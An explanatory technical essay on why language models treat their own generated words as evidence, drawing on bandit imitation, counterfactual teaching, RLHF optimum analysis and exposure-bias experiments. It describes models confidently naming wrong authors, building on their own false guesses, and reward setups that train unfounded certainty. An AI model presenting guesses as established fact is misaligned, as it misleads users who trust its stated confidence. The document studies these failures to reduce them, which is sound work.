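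Six short runs are only an illustration. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) simulated the same bandit for 2,000 rounds at many levels of noise. The intervening imitator matched the expert wherever the payouts carried any information. The conditioning imitator matched the expert at some settings, but at others it kept choosing the first arm it had tried and so was right only one time in five. A slight change in the noise could switch it between these outcomes. A less reliable expert was safer to imitate, because its choices carry less information about the hidden fact, so the imitator is misled less when it mistakes its own choices for the expert's.

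A short calculation explains the sudden switch. In the original bandit, an imitator that is almost sure of a wrong arm pulls it 60% of the time, and each pull strengthens the false belief more than the typical payout weakens it. On average, the odds of the wrong arm against the right one grow by about two thirds per round, so the belief sustains itself. If the best arm paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%, the payouts would outweigh the pulls and the false belief would fade. The effect reverses at payout rates of about 86% and 14%.

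These imitators applied the formulas directly, but a trained network learns the same behaviour. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent neural network on the bandit. Its choices closely followed the conditioning formula, and it did much worse than the expert once it had to act for itself. A shortage of data could not explain the gap, because the network was trained on an unlimited supply of fresh expert recordings.

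Even unlimited computing power would not remove the extra factor. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an idealised predictor that weighs, roughly speaking, every pattern a computer program could produce. When it models its own actions together with the world's responses, the weight of each hypothesis includes the probability it assigned to those actions. They call this a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action partly by what the choice would indicate about the world. They also prove that for some sequences of actions the predictor never converges on the right answer, even in a world that echoes each action back. This second result is limited because the proof relies on worst-case actions that the agent might never choose, and a standard correction to the probabilities removes the failure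 in any deterministic world.

### From arms to words

In a conversation, the words a model writes are its actions and the words other people write are its observations. The hidden θ stands for whatever the authors of the training text knew, intended or felt but did not write down. Ortega and colleagues take a sequence of four words, in which a person supplies x₁, the model writes x₂, the person supplies x₃ and the model has to predict x₄. Ordinary next-token prediction implies this belief about θ:

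P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The correct belief, P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃), leaves out the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁), because the model wrote x₂ without access to θ. The word x₂ still appears in the last factor, P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂), because the person is replying to it, and the prediction of x₄ depends on it too. A model that treated its own words as interventions would therefore still use them, both to finish its sentences grammatically and to understand "No, it's tacos" as a correction of what it had just written.

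Douglas and colleagues give an example closer to everyday use. Someone asks a model who wrote a research paper. The model is unsure and happens to produce the name Maxwell. At the next step, its context contains a statement that Maxwell is the author, and it continues as if that were true. Suppose the guess had a 20% chance of being right, and that statements of this kind in the training text are right 95% of the time. Conditioning on the statement raises the model's probability for Maxwell from 20% to 95%, although the correct probability is still 20%.

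The confident wording has the same origin. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that a human demonstrator may have information that the model imitating them lacks. People who name an author have usually checked, so they write without hedging, and the model copies the lack of hedging. Only the model's style is wrong until it takes its own unhedged sentence as evidence, which is when the delusion begins.

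The size of the error depends on the other evidence in the context. Suppose restaurant employees name the dish correctly 95% of the time. If the context leaves cheeseburgers and tacos equally likely, writing "cheeseburgers" raises the probability the model assigns to cheeseburgers from 50% to 95%. If the context already makes tacos 99% likely, the model writes "cheeseburgers" only about 6% of the time, and when it does, the probability it assigns to tacos falls only to 84%. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings because the observations nearly reveal the hidden fact.

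At the opposite extreme, Vuorio and colleagues expect the largest delusions where the expert's choices closely follow the hidden fact but the world's responses are noisy, or where the hidden fact always affects what the expert does but only sometimes affects what happens next. A long factual answer fits this description well. The people who wrote such answers knew their subject, and the model gets no observation until the user replies. In the bandit with hidden payouts, two pulls of one arm raise the belief in it from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.9. A model that can search the web or run code between sentences is less prone to such delusions, because the results are observations.

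The experts in these examples know the hidden fact completely, but few writers do. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends the analysis to experts who know only part of what is hidden, and to hidden facts that change during the episode. Partial knowledge makes the factor P(a | θ) less lopsided but does not remove it.

Ortega and colleagues add two ways the problem can spread beyond a single conversation. If text generated by a model goes into the training data of its successors, they treat its guesses as statements by informed authors, and retraining reinforces them. A prompt can also mislead a model. If a user opens with "The following trade made a large profit" to get a good suggestion, the model infers from this line what the market must have been like. But the user wrote the line before any trade took place, so it is an intervention, even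 though it came from outside the model, and provides no evidence about the market.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

To learn the intervening formula, a model needs training in which its own past actions really were uninformed. Ortega and colleagues propose the following procedure, here applied to the bandit:

1. The trainers pick the best arm at random and tell the expert, but not the model.
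2. The model gives a probability to each arm and draws one of them.
3. The expert, looking at the same history, names the arm they would pull now. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that arm.
4. The trainers discard the expert's choice. The arm the model drew goes into the history.
5. The model predicts whether that arm will pay out, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to what then happens.
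6. The next round starts from the extended history.

Step 5 is factual teaching, because the target is something that happened. Step 3 is counterfactual teaching, because the target is what the expert would have done, even though the history continues with what the model did. Step 3 penalizes the model only for giving too little probability to the expert's arm, not for the arm it drew.

In some training runs, the model opens with arm 3 and gets no payout. The model picked arm 3 blindly, so it is the best arm in just 7.7% of these runs, and the expert's next choice is arm 3 in 14% of them. Log-loss is lowest when predicted probabilities equal actual frequencies, so the model learns to predict arm 3 with 14% probability. In expert recordings that open with arm 3 and no payout, arm 3 is the best arm in a third of cases and the expert's next pull in 27%, so a model trained on recordings learns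 to predict 27%. The two cases can have the same network and loss, and differ only in who pulled the first arm.

Counterfactual teaching is nearly the same procedure as DAgger. Swamy and colleagues (2022) note that, with log-loss, it is equivalent to FORWARD, an earlier method by two of DAgger's authors. But DAgger is meant to correct exposure bias, while counterfactual teaching is meant to correct the confounding. An improvement after DAgger-style training therefore does not by itself show which problem the learner had.

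A further difficulty in applying the method to language is that the model in effect has to learn two versions of every token, because a token it wrote and the same token from a user call for different inferences. A history of three binary symbols then has 64 possible forms instead of 8. Chat formats mark whose turn it is, which gives the model the information to tell the two versions apart. But in supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, the people who wrote the assistant's turns could look things up, so the model learns that text in its own turn is well informed.

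Even if this training succeeded completely, a model that can't see the menu would still open with "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" half the time, because half of the experts would. The training changes what the model says next. An expert who finds that sentence in their own turn will build on it if it is true and take it back if it is false, so the model learns to take it back about half the time. It doesn't learn to say that it hasn't seen the menu, because no expert holding a menu would say that. To learn that answer, the model needs a teacher who responds as a sensible person without a menu would. Whether RLHF, which supplies only a score, can do the same needs a separate argument.

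### Why recordings cannot replace the expert

Developers have far more recorded text than experts willing to supervise a model live during training. Ortega and colleagues explain why recordings cannot replace those experts. Suppose a recording begins with the expert pulling arm 1, but the model pulls arm 3. The recording does not show what reward arm 3 would have given or what the expert would have done next, so the exercise cannot continue. Switching to a recording that begins with arm 3 would bring back the bias the exercise was meant to remove, because arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of those recordings, against 20% of all recordings. Collecting more recordings would not change the 60%.

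A more basic obstacle than the missing continuation is that recordings don't show what causes what. Ortega and colleagues mention a variant of the prize-or-frog problem in which the causal order is reversed: somebody opens a box, and the choice determines where the prize is. Recordings from this variant can look exactly like those from the original, half "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize". Yet P(prize | do(a)) is 1 in the variant and ½ in the original. Without an assumption about the causal order, no method can give the right answer in both cases, however many recordings it has.

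In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues have since proved that it is possible under strong assumptions. The hidden fact must stay fixed throughout each recording. There must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, and the expert in each must keep trying every action in every situation. A single recording then shows both how the world responds to each action and how the expert behaves in that world. The learner can treat each recording as a hypothesis, find the recordings that best match the responses it is getting, without counting its own choices as evidence, and act as the experts in those recordings did.

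The bandit problem comes close to meeting these conditions because the expert sometimes pulls each arm, but the prize-or-frog problem doesn't meet them because the expert never opens the wrong box. Human text looks much more like the prize-or-frog problem, since conversations are short and an employee who knows the menu doesn't describe it falsely to see how the customer reacts.

Vuorio and colleagues also describe a less demanding method, in which the learner has recordings of an expert and can act in the world but has no expert to consult. The learner first explores to find out how the hidden fact affects the world's responses. It then infers the hidden fact behind each recording from the responses in it, and learns to imitate what the expert did given that fact. The learner therefore needs evidence about what follows from actions taken without knowing the hidden fact, and a live expert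 is only one way to get it.

### Ordinary confounding in imitation learning

Researchers on imitation learning had already studied hidden common causes, and Ortega and colleagues state in a footnote that their problem is unrelated to this "observational confounding". *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates observational confounding with a simulated robot that has to cross a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, whose reading depends on both the direction and the wind. In the demonstrations, the expert tends to turn right when the compass points east, because an eastward gust causes both. The imitator learns to follow the compass and steers into walls when the wind changes.

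In the maze, the misleading signal is the compass, an observation that comes from outside the learner, and the remedy is to stop using it. Tagor and colleagues build on a test that uses a causal diagram to identify which observations are safe to rely on, and this test excludes the compass. In an auto-suggestive delusion, the misleading signal is the learner's own past action, and the learner can trust only its observations.

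Writers disagree about how separate the two problems are. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) lists them under different headings, while Douglas and colleagues write that a 2020 paper on confounded imitation had already described the delusion. The problems are probably related, since an expert who knows something the learner doesn't can cause both, but they need different remedies. Discarding the compass would not help the bandit imitator, because none of its observations are misleading. The robot can take a wrong turn on its first step, before it has any past actions to misread, so treating past actions as interventions would not help it.

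## Theory: whether feedback training removes the confounding

Counterfactual teaching prevents auto-suggestive delusions, but it requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and demonstrates the right action at every step. RLHF has no such expert, only a score for each answer. Esanu reaches the opposite conclusion from Douglas and colleagues about what such feedback can achieve. Neither argument quite fits RLHF, because Esanu's depends partly on the network's design and the theorems of Douglas and colleagues concern retraining on real outcomes. The formula for the best possible RLHF model gives a more definite answer, which depends on what the raters know and on how close training keeps the model to its starting point.

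### Esanu's argument that delusions persist

According to Esanu, a language model treats the words it observes and the words it produces alike, as tokens in one sequence, so it conditions on its own words when it should treat them as interventions. Human feedback constrains the model to produce more relevant text, which reduces exposure bias. But RLHF does not explicitly address the confusion of actions with observations, so she concludes that the confounding and the resulting delusions remain.

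In Esanu's main example, a user asks ChatGPT for references on a topic, and the list names Ludwig Wittgenstein as the author of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book by Saul Kripke. Esanu treats the theme of the list as the confounder because it determines both the authors and the titles that appear. If the model has learned ten authors and a few dozen titles on the theme, and the user asks for eleven entries, the model fills the last entry by reusing one of the ten names it has already listed. It treats that name as an observation and attaches a new title to it with complete confidence.

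The theme is a poor candidate for the hidden fact because the user states it in the request. When the common cause is visible, P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are equal and no delusion arises. The library catalogue is a better candidate, because people who compile reading lists have usually checked who wrote each book, and the model has not. On this reading, the first false pairing is only a wrong guess, which ignorance would explain equally well. The delusion begins if the model then treats the pairing as established, for example by describing the book as Wittgenstein's reflections on his own work.

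The larger gap in the argument is the inference that the confounding remains because RLHF does not explicitly address it. A training method can change a model's inferences without representing causes. Counterfactual teaching uses ordinary log-loss, and Ortega and colleagues allow the learner to be a single sequence predictor that treats both actions and observations as symbols. The predictor learns the intervening formula because of who chose the actions in its training histories. For RLHF, we likewise need to ask who wrote the text and what they knew.

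Two of Esanu's supporting steps also fail. She likens teacher forcing to counterfactual teaching, presumably because in both the learner makes a prediction, sees the expert's choice and is penalized for differing from it. But teacher forcing then puts the expert's token into the history, while counterfactual teaching keeps the learner's own, and in the bandit problem that difference alone determines which formula the model learns. Teacher forcing can hardly be a remedy, because GPT-3 was trained with it and Esanu counts GPT-3 among the models most prone to delusions.

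She also says that both methods assume a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a running memory, and infers that transformers cannot really learn what counterfactual teaching is meant to teach. But Ortega and colleagues state that the learner's memory can be a recurrent network or a transformer, and their proof that the method works assumes only that the network can represent the right answer. Recurrence also does not protect a model from delusions. The network that Vuorio and colleagues trained on recordings of the bandit expert was recurrent, and it still learned the conditioning formula.

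A narrower version of Esanu's claim holds despite these objections. RLHF contains no step designed to make a model treat its own words as interventions, so any such effect depends on circumstances. She accepts that human feedback can partially address the problem.

Esanu builds a wider claim about private language on the argument. Wittgenstein held that nobody can follow a rule privately, because thinking one was following the rule would then be the same as following it. Esanu accepts that a language model cannot have a private language in this strict sense, but suggests that it may develop one in a weak sense, by producing text that departs systematically from human usage, and further with each retraining on its own output. This drift requires generated text to go back into training uncorrected. RLHF is a poor example because people's judgements affect which parts of the model's output the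 training reinforces. Those judgements come from outside the speaker, and Esanu says language models lack such outside judgement.

### Retraining on real outcomes

Douglas and colleagues prove that a model loses its delusions if it retrains on its own actions and their actual outcomes. In the prize-or-frog problem, the model opens boxes at random and records what it finds, which is a frog half the time. Ordinary log-loss training on these recordings teaches the model that opening a box gives an even chance of the prize. Each hidden fact θ has weight P(θ) in the recordings, as the intervening formula requires.

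This procedure needs no expert, a large practical advantage over counterfactual teaching. It corresponds to factual teaching alone. Douglas and colleagues choose actions by conditioning the model on success instead of consulting an expert.

The proof requires that the hidden fact varies independently of what the model does, and that the model observes the true result. It covers a game with one hidden observation and one action, and is then briefly extended to longer histories. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that they have formally considered only single-step hidden states. The result also concerns the model's predictions, not how often it succeeds. A model that has lost its delusion about the boxes still finds the prize only half the time.

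Their formal definition of delusion fits this result badly. It measures how far the informed expert's choices differ from the uninformed model's, and that difference cannot disappear while the fact stays hidden from the model. The proof and the padlock experiment in the same paper use the error in the model's predictions of outcomes, which is a more useful measure.

RLHF differs from the procedure in the proof, where the outcome is part of the recording and the model learns to predict it. The RLHF score never appears in the text, and the chat model isn't trained to predict it. The score only makes some answers more likely and others less likely. RLHF could therefore stop a model from acting on a false belief without correcting its predictions. For example, a fast-food chatbot might learn not to insist on cheeseburgers but still have the customer order one when asked to write the customer's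 next line.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

The second flaw that Douglas and colleagues study also comes from confounding, but the hidden factor is the player rather than the state of the world. Their example is a three-round card game in which the player lays a diamond or a heart each round. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. Playing a heart in the first round wins with probability ½ whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses.

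Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. One eighth of all games are wins with three diamonds, and one quarter are wins that open with a heart. Two thirds of winning games therefore open with a heart, and a perfect predictor conditioned on winning opens with a heart at the same rate. Yet it would always win if it opened with a diamond, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with two more, and the model would copy that.

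Predictor-policy incoherence is the mismatch between the future play assumed in the model's predictions and the play the model would actually produce. When a random player opens with a diamond, they usually lose, so the model avoids opening with one, even though it would play the next moves perfectly. The model is therefore too cautious about plans that need several good steps in a row.

To state this formally, let G(π) be the policy that results from running π, keeping only the successful runs and retraining on them:

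G(π)(a | s) = P_π(a | s, success)

where s is the situation and a the action. The incoherence of π is the sum over all situations of KL(G(π)(a | s) ‖ π(a | s)). If it is zero, another round of retraining changes nothing. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating G leads, in the limit, to an optimal policy, and that incoherence falls to zero.

In the card game, the share of games that open with a diamond starts at 1/2, drops to 1/3 after one round of training, and then rises to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 over the next four rounds. After ten rounds it is above 99%. The first round makes the opening move worse but raises the overall win rate from 3/8 to 2/3, because the later moves improve immediately. From then on, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so each later round doubles the odds of a diamond opening.

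Ortega and colleagues warn that conditioning on a goal can mislead a model in the same way as the prompt about a profitable trade. Retraining on real outcomes counteracts this if it is repeated, since each new round weights an action by how often it succeeded when the model itself took it.

The theorem applies to problems with finitely many situations and actions and a fixed maximum length. The starting policy must have full support, meaning it gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation. Each run must end in success or failure, and the retraining must use that outcome. The result holds in the limit of unlimited rounds of exact retraining.

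In theory, language models meet the first two conditions, because answers have a maximum length and the output layer gives every token some probability. But an answer with a probability of one in a billion will not appear among the samples in practice, so training cannot reinforce it. True outcomes are harder to obtain, because a rater's approval is not the same as success. Douglas and colleagues say that RLHF often resolves both flaws, but they list the effect of RLHF and DPO on incoherence as a question for future work.

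### What RLHF changes and what it keeps

The answers in RLHF have the property that expert recordings lack. The model samples an answer y from the prompt x, using the same parameters whatever the hidden fact θ happens to be. The answer reflects what the model has already learned, but it adds no evidence about θ:

P(θ | x, y) = P(θ | x)

This makes the answer, and every token in it, an intervention. When a rater who can see the menu scores the chatbot's claims about it, the average score for "cheeseburgers" depends on how often restaurants serve cheeseburgers, not on how often employees are right when they say they serve them. To this extent, Douglas and colleagues are correct that training on a model's own output supplies unconfounded evidence.

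How much use the model makes of that evidence depends on the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the model with the highest possible value of the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

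E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

for any one prompt. The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it. Repeated goal-conditioning has the same form. For a problem with a single action, Douglas and colleagues show that k rounds of goal-conditioning make the probability of action a proportional to π₀(a) · P(success | a)^k. If the reward is log P(success | a), this is the RLHF optimum with β = 1/k, so a penalty of β = 0.1 gives the same policy as ten rounds.

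For two possible answers to the same prompt, the constant Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

RLHF therefore multiplies the reference model's odds. If two answers have equal rewards, the trained model keeps the reference model's odds between them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this an algorithmic bias and finds that replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance does not remove it. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, so does the trained model, however good the answer is, which is why the theorem of Douglas and colleagues requires full support.

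This inheritance matters for the confounding because the reference model is normally the SFT model, which tends to treat text in its own turn as well informed. The reward can outweigh this tendency only if it is sufficiently lower for answers that show the tendency than for answers that don't.

Incoherence depends on β in the same way. If the reference model plays the card game at random and the reward is the chance of winning, the best RLHF model opens with a diamond 97% of the time at β = 0.1 but only 46% of the time at β = 1, slightly less often than the random players.

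A very small β also causes problems. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. The model's answers then lose their variety, and its probabilities no longer reflect any uncertainty. Training runs may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with simply stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. The β in the formula is therefore best understood as a measure of everything that keeps the model close to that starting point, including early stopping.

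### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A user asks who wrote a paper. Given everything the model has learned, two authors are equally likely. The model can confidently name one of them or hedge. The SFT model copies people who had looked the author up, so it sounds confident 98% of the time. Raters check the answer and give +1 if it is confident and right, −1 if it is confident and wrong, and 0.2 if it hedges.

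An answer that sounds certain is right half the time, so its average score is 0. The formula uses this average because the model cannot make its answer depend on a fact it doesn't have. At β = 0.1, certainty has weight 0.98 · e⁰ = 0.98 and hedging has weight 0.02 · e² = 0.148. The trained model sounds certain with probability 0.98/(0.98 + 0.148), or about 87%. At β = 0.02, the weight of hedging rises to 0.02 · e¹⁰, or about 440, and the model almost never sounds certain.

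| Score for a certain answer | Score for hedging | β | Share of certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | – | 98% |
| +1 if right, −1 if wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 | 87% |
| +1 if right, −1 if wrong | 0.2 | 0.05 | 47% |
| +1 if right, −1 if wrong | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 0.6, because raters cannot check | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.96% |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 0.1 | 99.99% |

The raters in the first three trained cases are equally well informed and apply the same standard, so the whole difference comes from β. The scoring also does not teach the model to hedge about everything, because answering with certainty scores higher on average than hedging whenever the chance of being right is above 60%. For example, if the model's knowledge makes one author 90% likely, naming that author with certainty scores 0.8 on average, compared with 0.2 for hedging.

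The example so far covers only the model's first statement, but a delusion affects the statements that follow. Suppose the model has already named one of the authors. Its next sentence can either build on the name or withdraw it, and the SFT model withdraws it 2% of the time. If the same scores apply to the finished answer, the calculation is the same as before, and after feedback training at β = 0.1 the model still builds on its guess 87% of the time.

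Now suppose the raters cannot find out who wrote the paper. They like clear answers, so they give a confident answer a reward of 0.6 whether or not it is right. At β = 0.1, hedging falls from one answer in 50 to about one in 2,700. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes the error worse by reducing hedging further, because the model follows the mistaken reward more closely.

There is some evidence that real reward models behave like these raters. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, even when the answer was marked as rejected in the test set. The test used explicit confidence scores, so it does not show directly how reward models treat an assured tone.

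In the last case in the table, the raters are perfectly informed, but certainty still becomes more common. Wrong answers carry no penalty in that case, so a guess is always worth making. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that the reward scheme also affects overconfidence in practice. It trained three small models with a range of schemes and ranked the schemes by how strongly they should encourage overconfidence. The trained models' overconfidence largely followed that ranking, except for one model that often broke the required answer format.

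### When feedback can remove the confounding

The formula and the example together imply four conditions.

1. The reward must reflect the hidden fact, and on average a guess that sounds certain must score worse than admitting ignorance. Raters who cannot check the answer fail the first half of this condition, and a reward that ignores wrong answers fails the second. (Hidden differences between raters can distort the scores too.)
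2. The KL penalty must be weak enough. For one answer to overtake another, its advantage in reward has to exceed β times the logarithm of the reference model's odds against it. In the example the odds are 49 to 1 and the advantage is 0.2, so β has to be below about 0.05.
3. The answers must be the model's own samples. This applies to the comparisons behind the reward model as well as to the reinforcement learning.
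4. The contexts must include the model's own earlier turns, which requires training on conversations and not only on single answers.

The third condition matters because a reward model receives the prompt and the answer but usually not the hidden fact. If well-informed people wrote the answers in its training data, the certain answers were mostly right, and the reward model learns to score certainty highly. If they were right 95% of the time, the average score for certainty is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, even though raters checked every answer. A chat model that trains against this score at β = 0.1 sounds certain more than 99.99% of the time, although its claims are right only half the time, because the reward model makes the original mistake of treating uninformed statements as informed ones.

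As for the fourth condition, a model that trains on single answers can learn to withdraw a guess within the same answer. But the fast-food chatbot makes its mistake in a later answer, when it returns to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it. If the earlier assistant turns in its training prompts were written by people who could see the menu, or by a better-informed model, those turns are evidence of what is on the menu, and training rewards the chatbot for relying on them.

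DPO on stored pairs can meet the first two conditions. People with access to the facts can label the pairs, and β has the same role as in RLHF because both methods have the same optimum. DPO does not meet the third and fourth conditions when the text came from other writers. For instance, the large Qwen 3 model that generated SmolLM 3's chosen answers had presumably learned many facts that the smaller model had not. A confident answer from the large model may be rightly preferred because it is correct, but DPO then makes the smaller model more likely to answer similar questions just as confidently, including those whose answers it has not learned.

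DPO also handles rare behaviour poorly. It treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the reward of an answer, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this quantity is poorly calibrated where the reference model's probability is small. If the reference model hardly ever hedges or takes back a claim, DPO's estimate is least reliable for answers that do.

Stored pairs can help with the confounding even if they are old. An earlier checkpoint without the menu had to guess, just as the current model does, so its answers are interventions too. DPO on a model's own older answers, labeled by people who know the facts, could therefore reduce the confounding while leaving some exposure bias. RLHF trains on the model's latest output, so it may reduce exposure bias, but if the raters cannot check the answers, it can make unfounded certainty more common. In that case, Esanu's conclusion would hold because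 the raters don't know the facts, not because the model is a transformer.

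## Experiments: sequence-level training before chat models

In 2015, before chat models, several groups trained small language models on their own output for translation, image captioning and headline writing. One stated motive was to reduce exposure bias, but nobody measured how much harm it does until years later. Those measurements help in judging the earlier remedies, because a higher score after such training doesn't show that exposure bias had been limiting the model.

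### Measuring exposure bias

If exposure bias matters, a model should write better after a human-written opening than after one of its own. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this on a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They gave it openings of 20 to 60 words of each kind, let it write 20 more words, and computed

EB-M = score after real openings / score after the model's own openings

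The score can be any standard measure of quality or variety, such as BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words in a text also occur in human reference texts, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. An EB-M of 1 means the kind of opening made no difference. The transformer's ratios were between 0.998 and 1.008 and hardly rose as the openings got longer.

A second metric, EB-C, measures only next-word prediction. It divides the model's average prediction error after its own openings by its average error after real ones. Suppose real texts begin with A or B equally often, and the model predicts the next word perfectly after B but with an error of 0.4 after A. Its average error after real openings is 0.2. If the model begins with A 90% of the time, its average error after its own openings is 0.36, and EB-C is 1.8. He and colleagues doubt that log-loss training would produce such a model, because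 poor predictions after A suggest that A was rare in training, so the model should seldom write it.

Computing EB-C requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for human text. He et al. therefore used text generated by a large trained model in place of human text and trained a smaller model on it. The ratios were between 1.00 and 1.03. Raters scored the quality of the first model's continuations of 60-word openings at 3.61 out of 5 after real openings and 3.59 after ones the model had generated.

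Larger disturbances did do harm. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real openings, the next-word error nearly doubled. But the more the model wrote after that, the less the shuffling affected the quality of its text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. This contradicts the assumption in LeCun's argument that errors are permanent, at least for errors that make text less fluent. These metrics would largely miss a false statement that the model goes on to elaborate in good prose. A ratio near 1 also doesn't mean that the text is good. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignores its context altogether has no exposure bias and so passes, however badly it writes.

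Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion with a different test in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*. They compared completions of openings from the training set with completions of unseen openings, and found that as openings got longer, quality fell faster for the unseen ones. He and colleagues object that both kinds of opening are human-written, so the test measures generalisation to new text. Schmidt considers that generalisation the real problem.

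Arora and colleagues measured total error over much longer texts. They took GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave it 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article and let it write up to a length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia acted as the expert. The error at each token is the average of log(o/p), where o is the expert's probability for the next token and p the model's. Let R(l) be the total error over l tokens when the model conditions on its own text, and ε(l) the average error per token on the expert's text. Then

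accumulated error = R(l) / ε(l)

excess error = 100% · (R(l) − l·ε(l)) / (l·ε(l))

If errors don't accumulate, R(l) equals l·ε(l) and the excess is zero. An error of 0.1 per token on the expert's text would total 50 over 500 tokens. If the total is 80 when the model writes the 500 tokens itself, the excess is 60%.

| How the software picks each token | Excess error | Share of repeated four-token runs |
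|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities | 25% | 0.16 |

Beam search keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step and continues all of them. It made GPT-2 repeat the same sentence over and over, as did always taking the most likely token. Perplexity, the usual test-set measure of a language model, was a poor predictor of this problem. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on the expert's text, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text.

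Arora and colleagues report that accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length, as the worst-case bound allows. The growth may have had that shape, but the error was far below the bound. If R were 500²ε after 500 tokens, the excess would be about 50,000%, whereas the measured excess was 25% to 70%. Part of that excess may also have another cause. The expert had been fine-tuned on Wikipedia and GPT-2 had not, so GPT-2's text could drift towards the general web style of its training data as it got longer. The two models may disagree on such text for reasons unrelated to mistakes. The experiment varied only how tokens were picked, so it shows that this choice affects error accumulation but doesn't test whether a change in training would reduce it.

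The two sets of results are compatible if exposure bias is small over a few dozen words and becomes noticeable over several hundred. The results also rely on different measures. The distances in EB-C have an upper limit, which restricts how much one terrible prediction can add, whereas log(o/p) has no upper limit.

### Exposure bias in unfamiliar territory

Whereas He et al. tested their model on the kind of text it was trained on, Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English translation models on medical texts and tested them on law, computing, the Koran and film subtitles as well. Their main measure was the share of hallucinations, meaning translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", which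 resembles the wording of a medicine leaflet. People judged 33% to 35% of the translations in the unfamiliar fields to be hallucinations, compared with 1% to 2% for medical texts.

To find out why, Wang and Sennrich averaged the probability that the translator gave to the t-th token over many sentences:

average over sentences of P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the source sentence. They did this once for the correct translations and once for "distractors", random medical sentences of the same length. In unfamiliar fields, the translator preferred the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that it gave both about the same probability. Once it had begun a sentence about medicines, the source text no longer counted against finishing it. For medical sources, the first few tokens favoured the correct translation so strongly that the translator rarely started down the wrong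 path.

Wang and Sennrich then trained their models further with minimum risk training, which samples several translations from the model and shifts probability towards those with better scores. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one set-up and from 33% to 26% in another, and the gap in probability between correct translations and distractors widened. Quality on medical texts, which were familiar to the models, stayed about the same, so testing only on familiar text would not have shown the benefit.

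These results also explain a long-standing puzzle in translation, which is why a more thorough search for the most probable output can make the output worse. When the search keeps more candidates, a hallucination is more likely to survive the first few tokens, after which continuing it carries no penalty in probability. When the beam grew from 1 candidate to 50, hallucinations rose from 27% to 39% with ordinary training and from 24% to 32% after minimum risk training.

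Most of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training, so Wang and Sennrich attribute them only partly to exposure bias. They infer even this partial role from the improvement under minimum risk training, which changes what the model is rewarded for as well as what it conditions on, so the improvement could have come from either change. Their best evidence that minimum risk training did more than raise general quality is a comparison with label smoothing, a standard way of making a model less certain in training. Label smoothing raised BLEU more than minimum risk training did but hardly changed the share of hallucinations.

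### Scheduled sampling

One early remedy kept the log-loss and changed only the context. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed this procedure:

1. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the token in the training text.
2. With probability ε, the true token goes into the context. Otherwise a token sampled from the model does.
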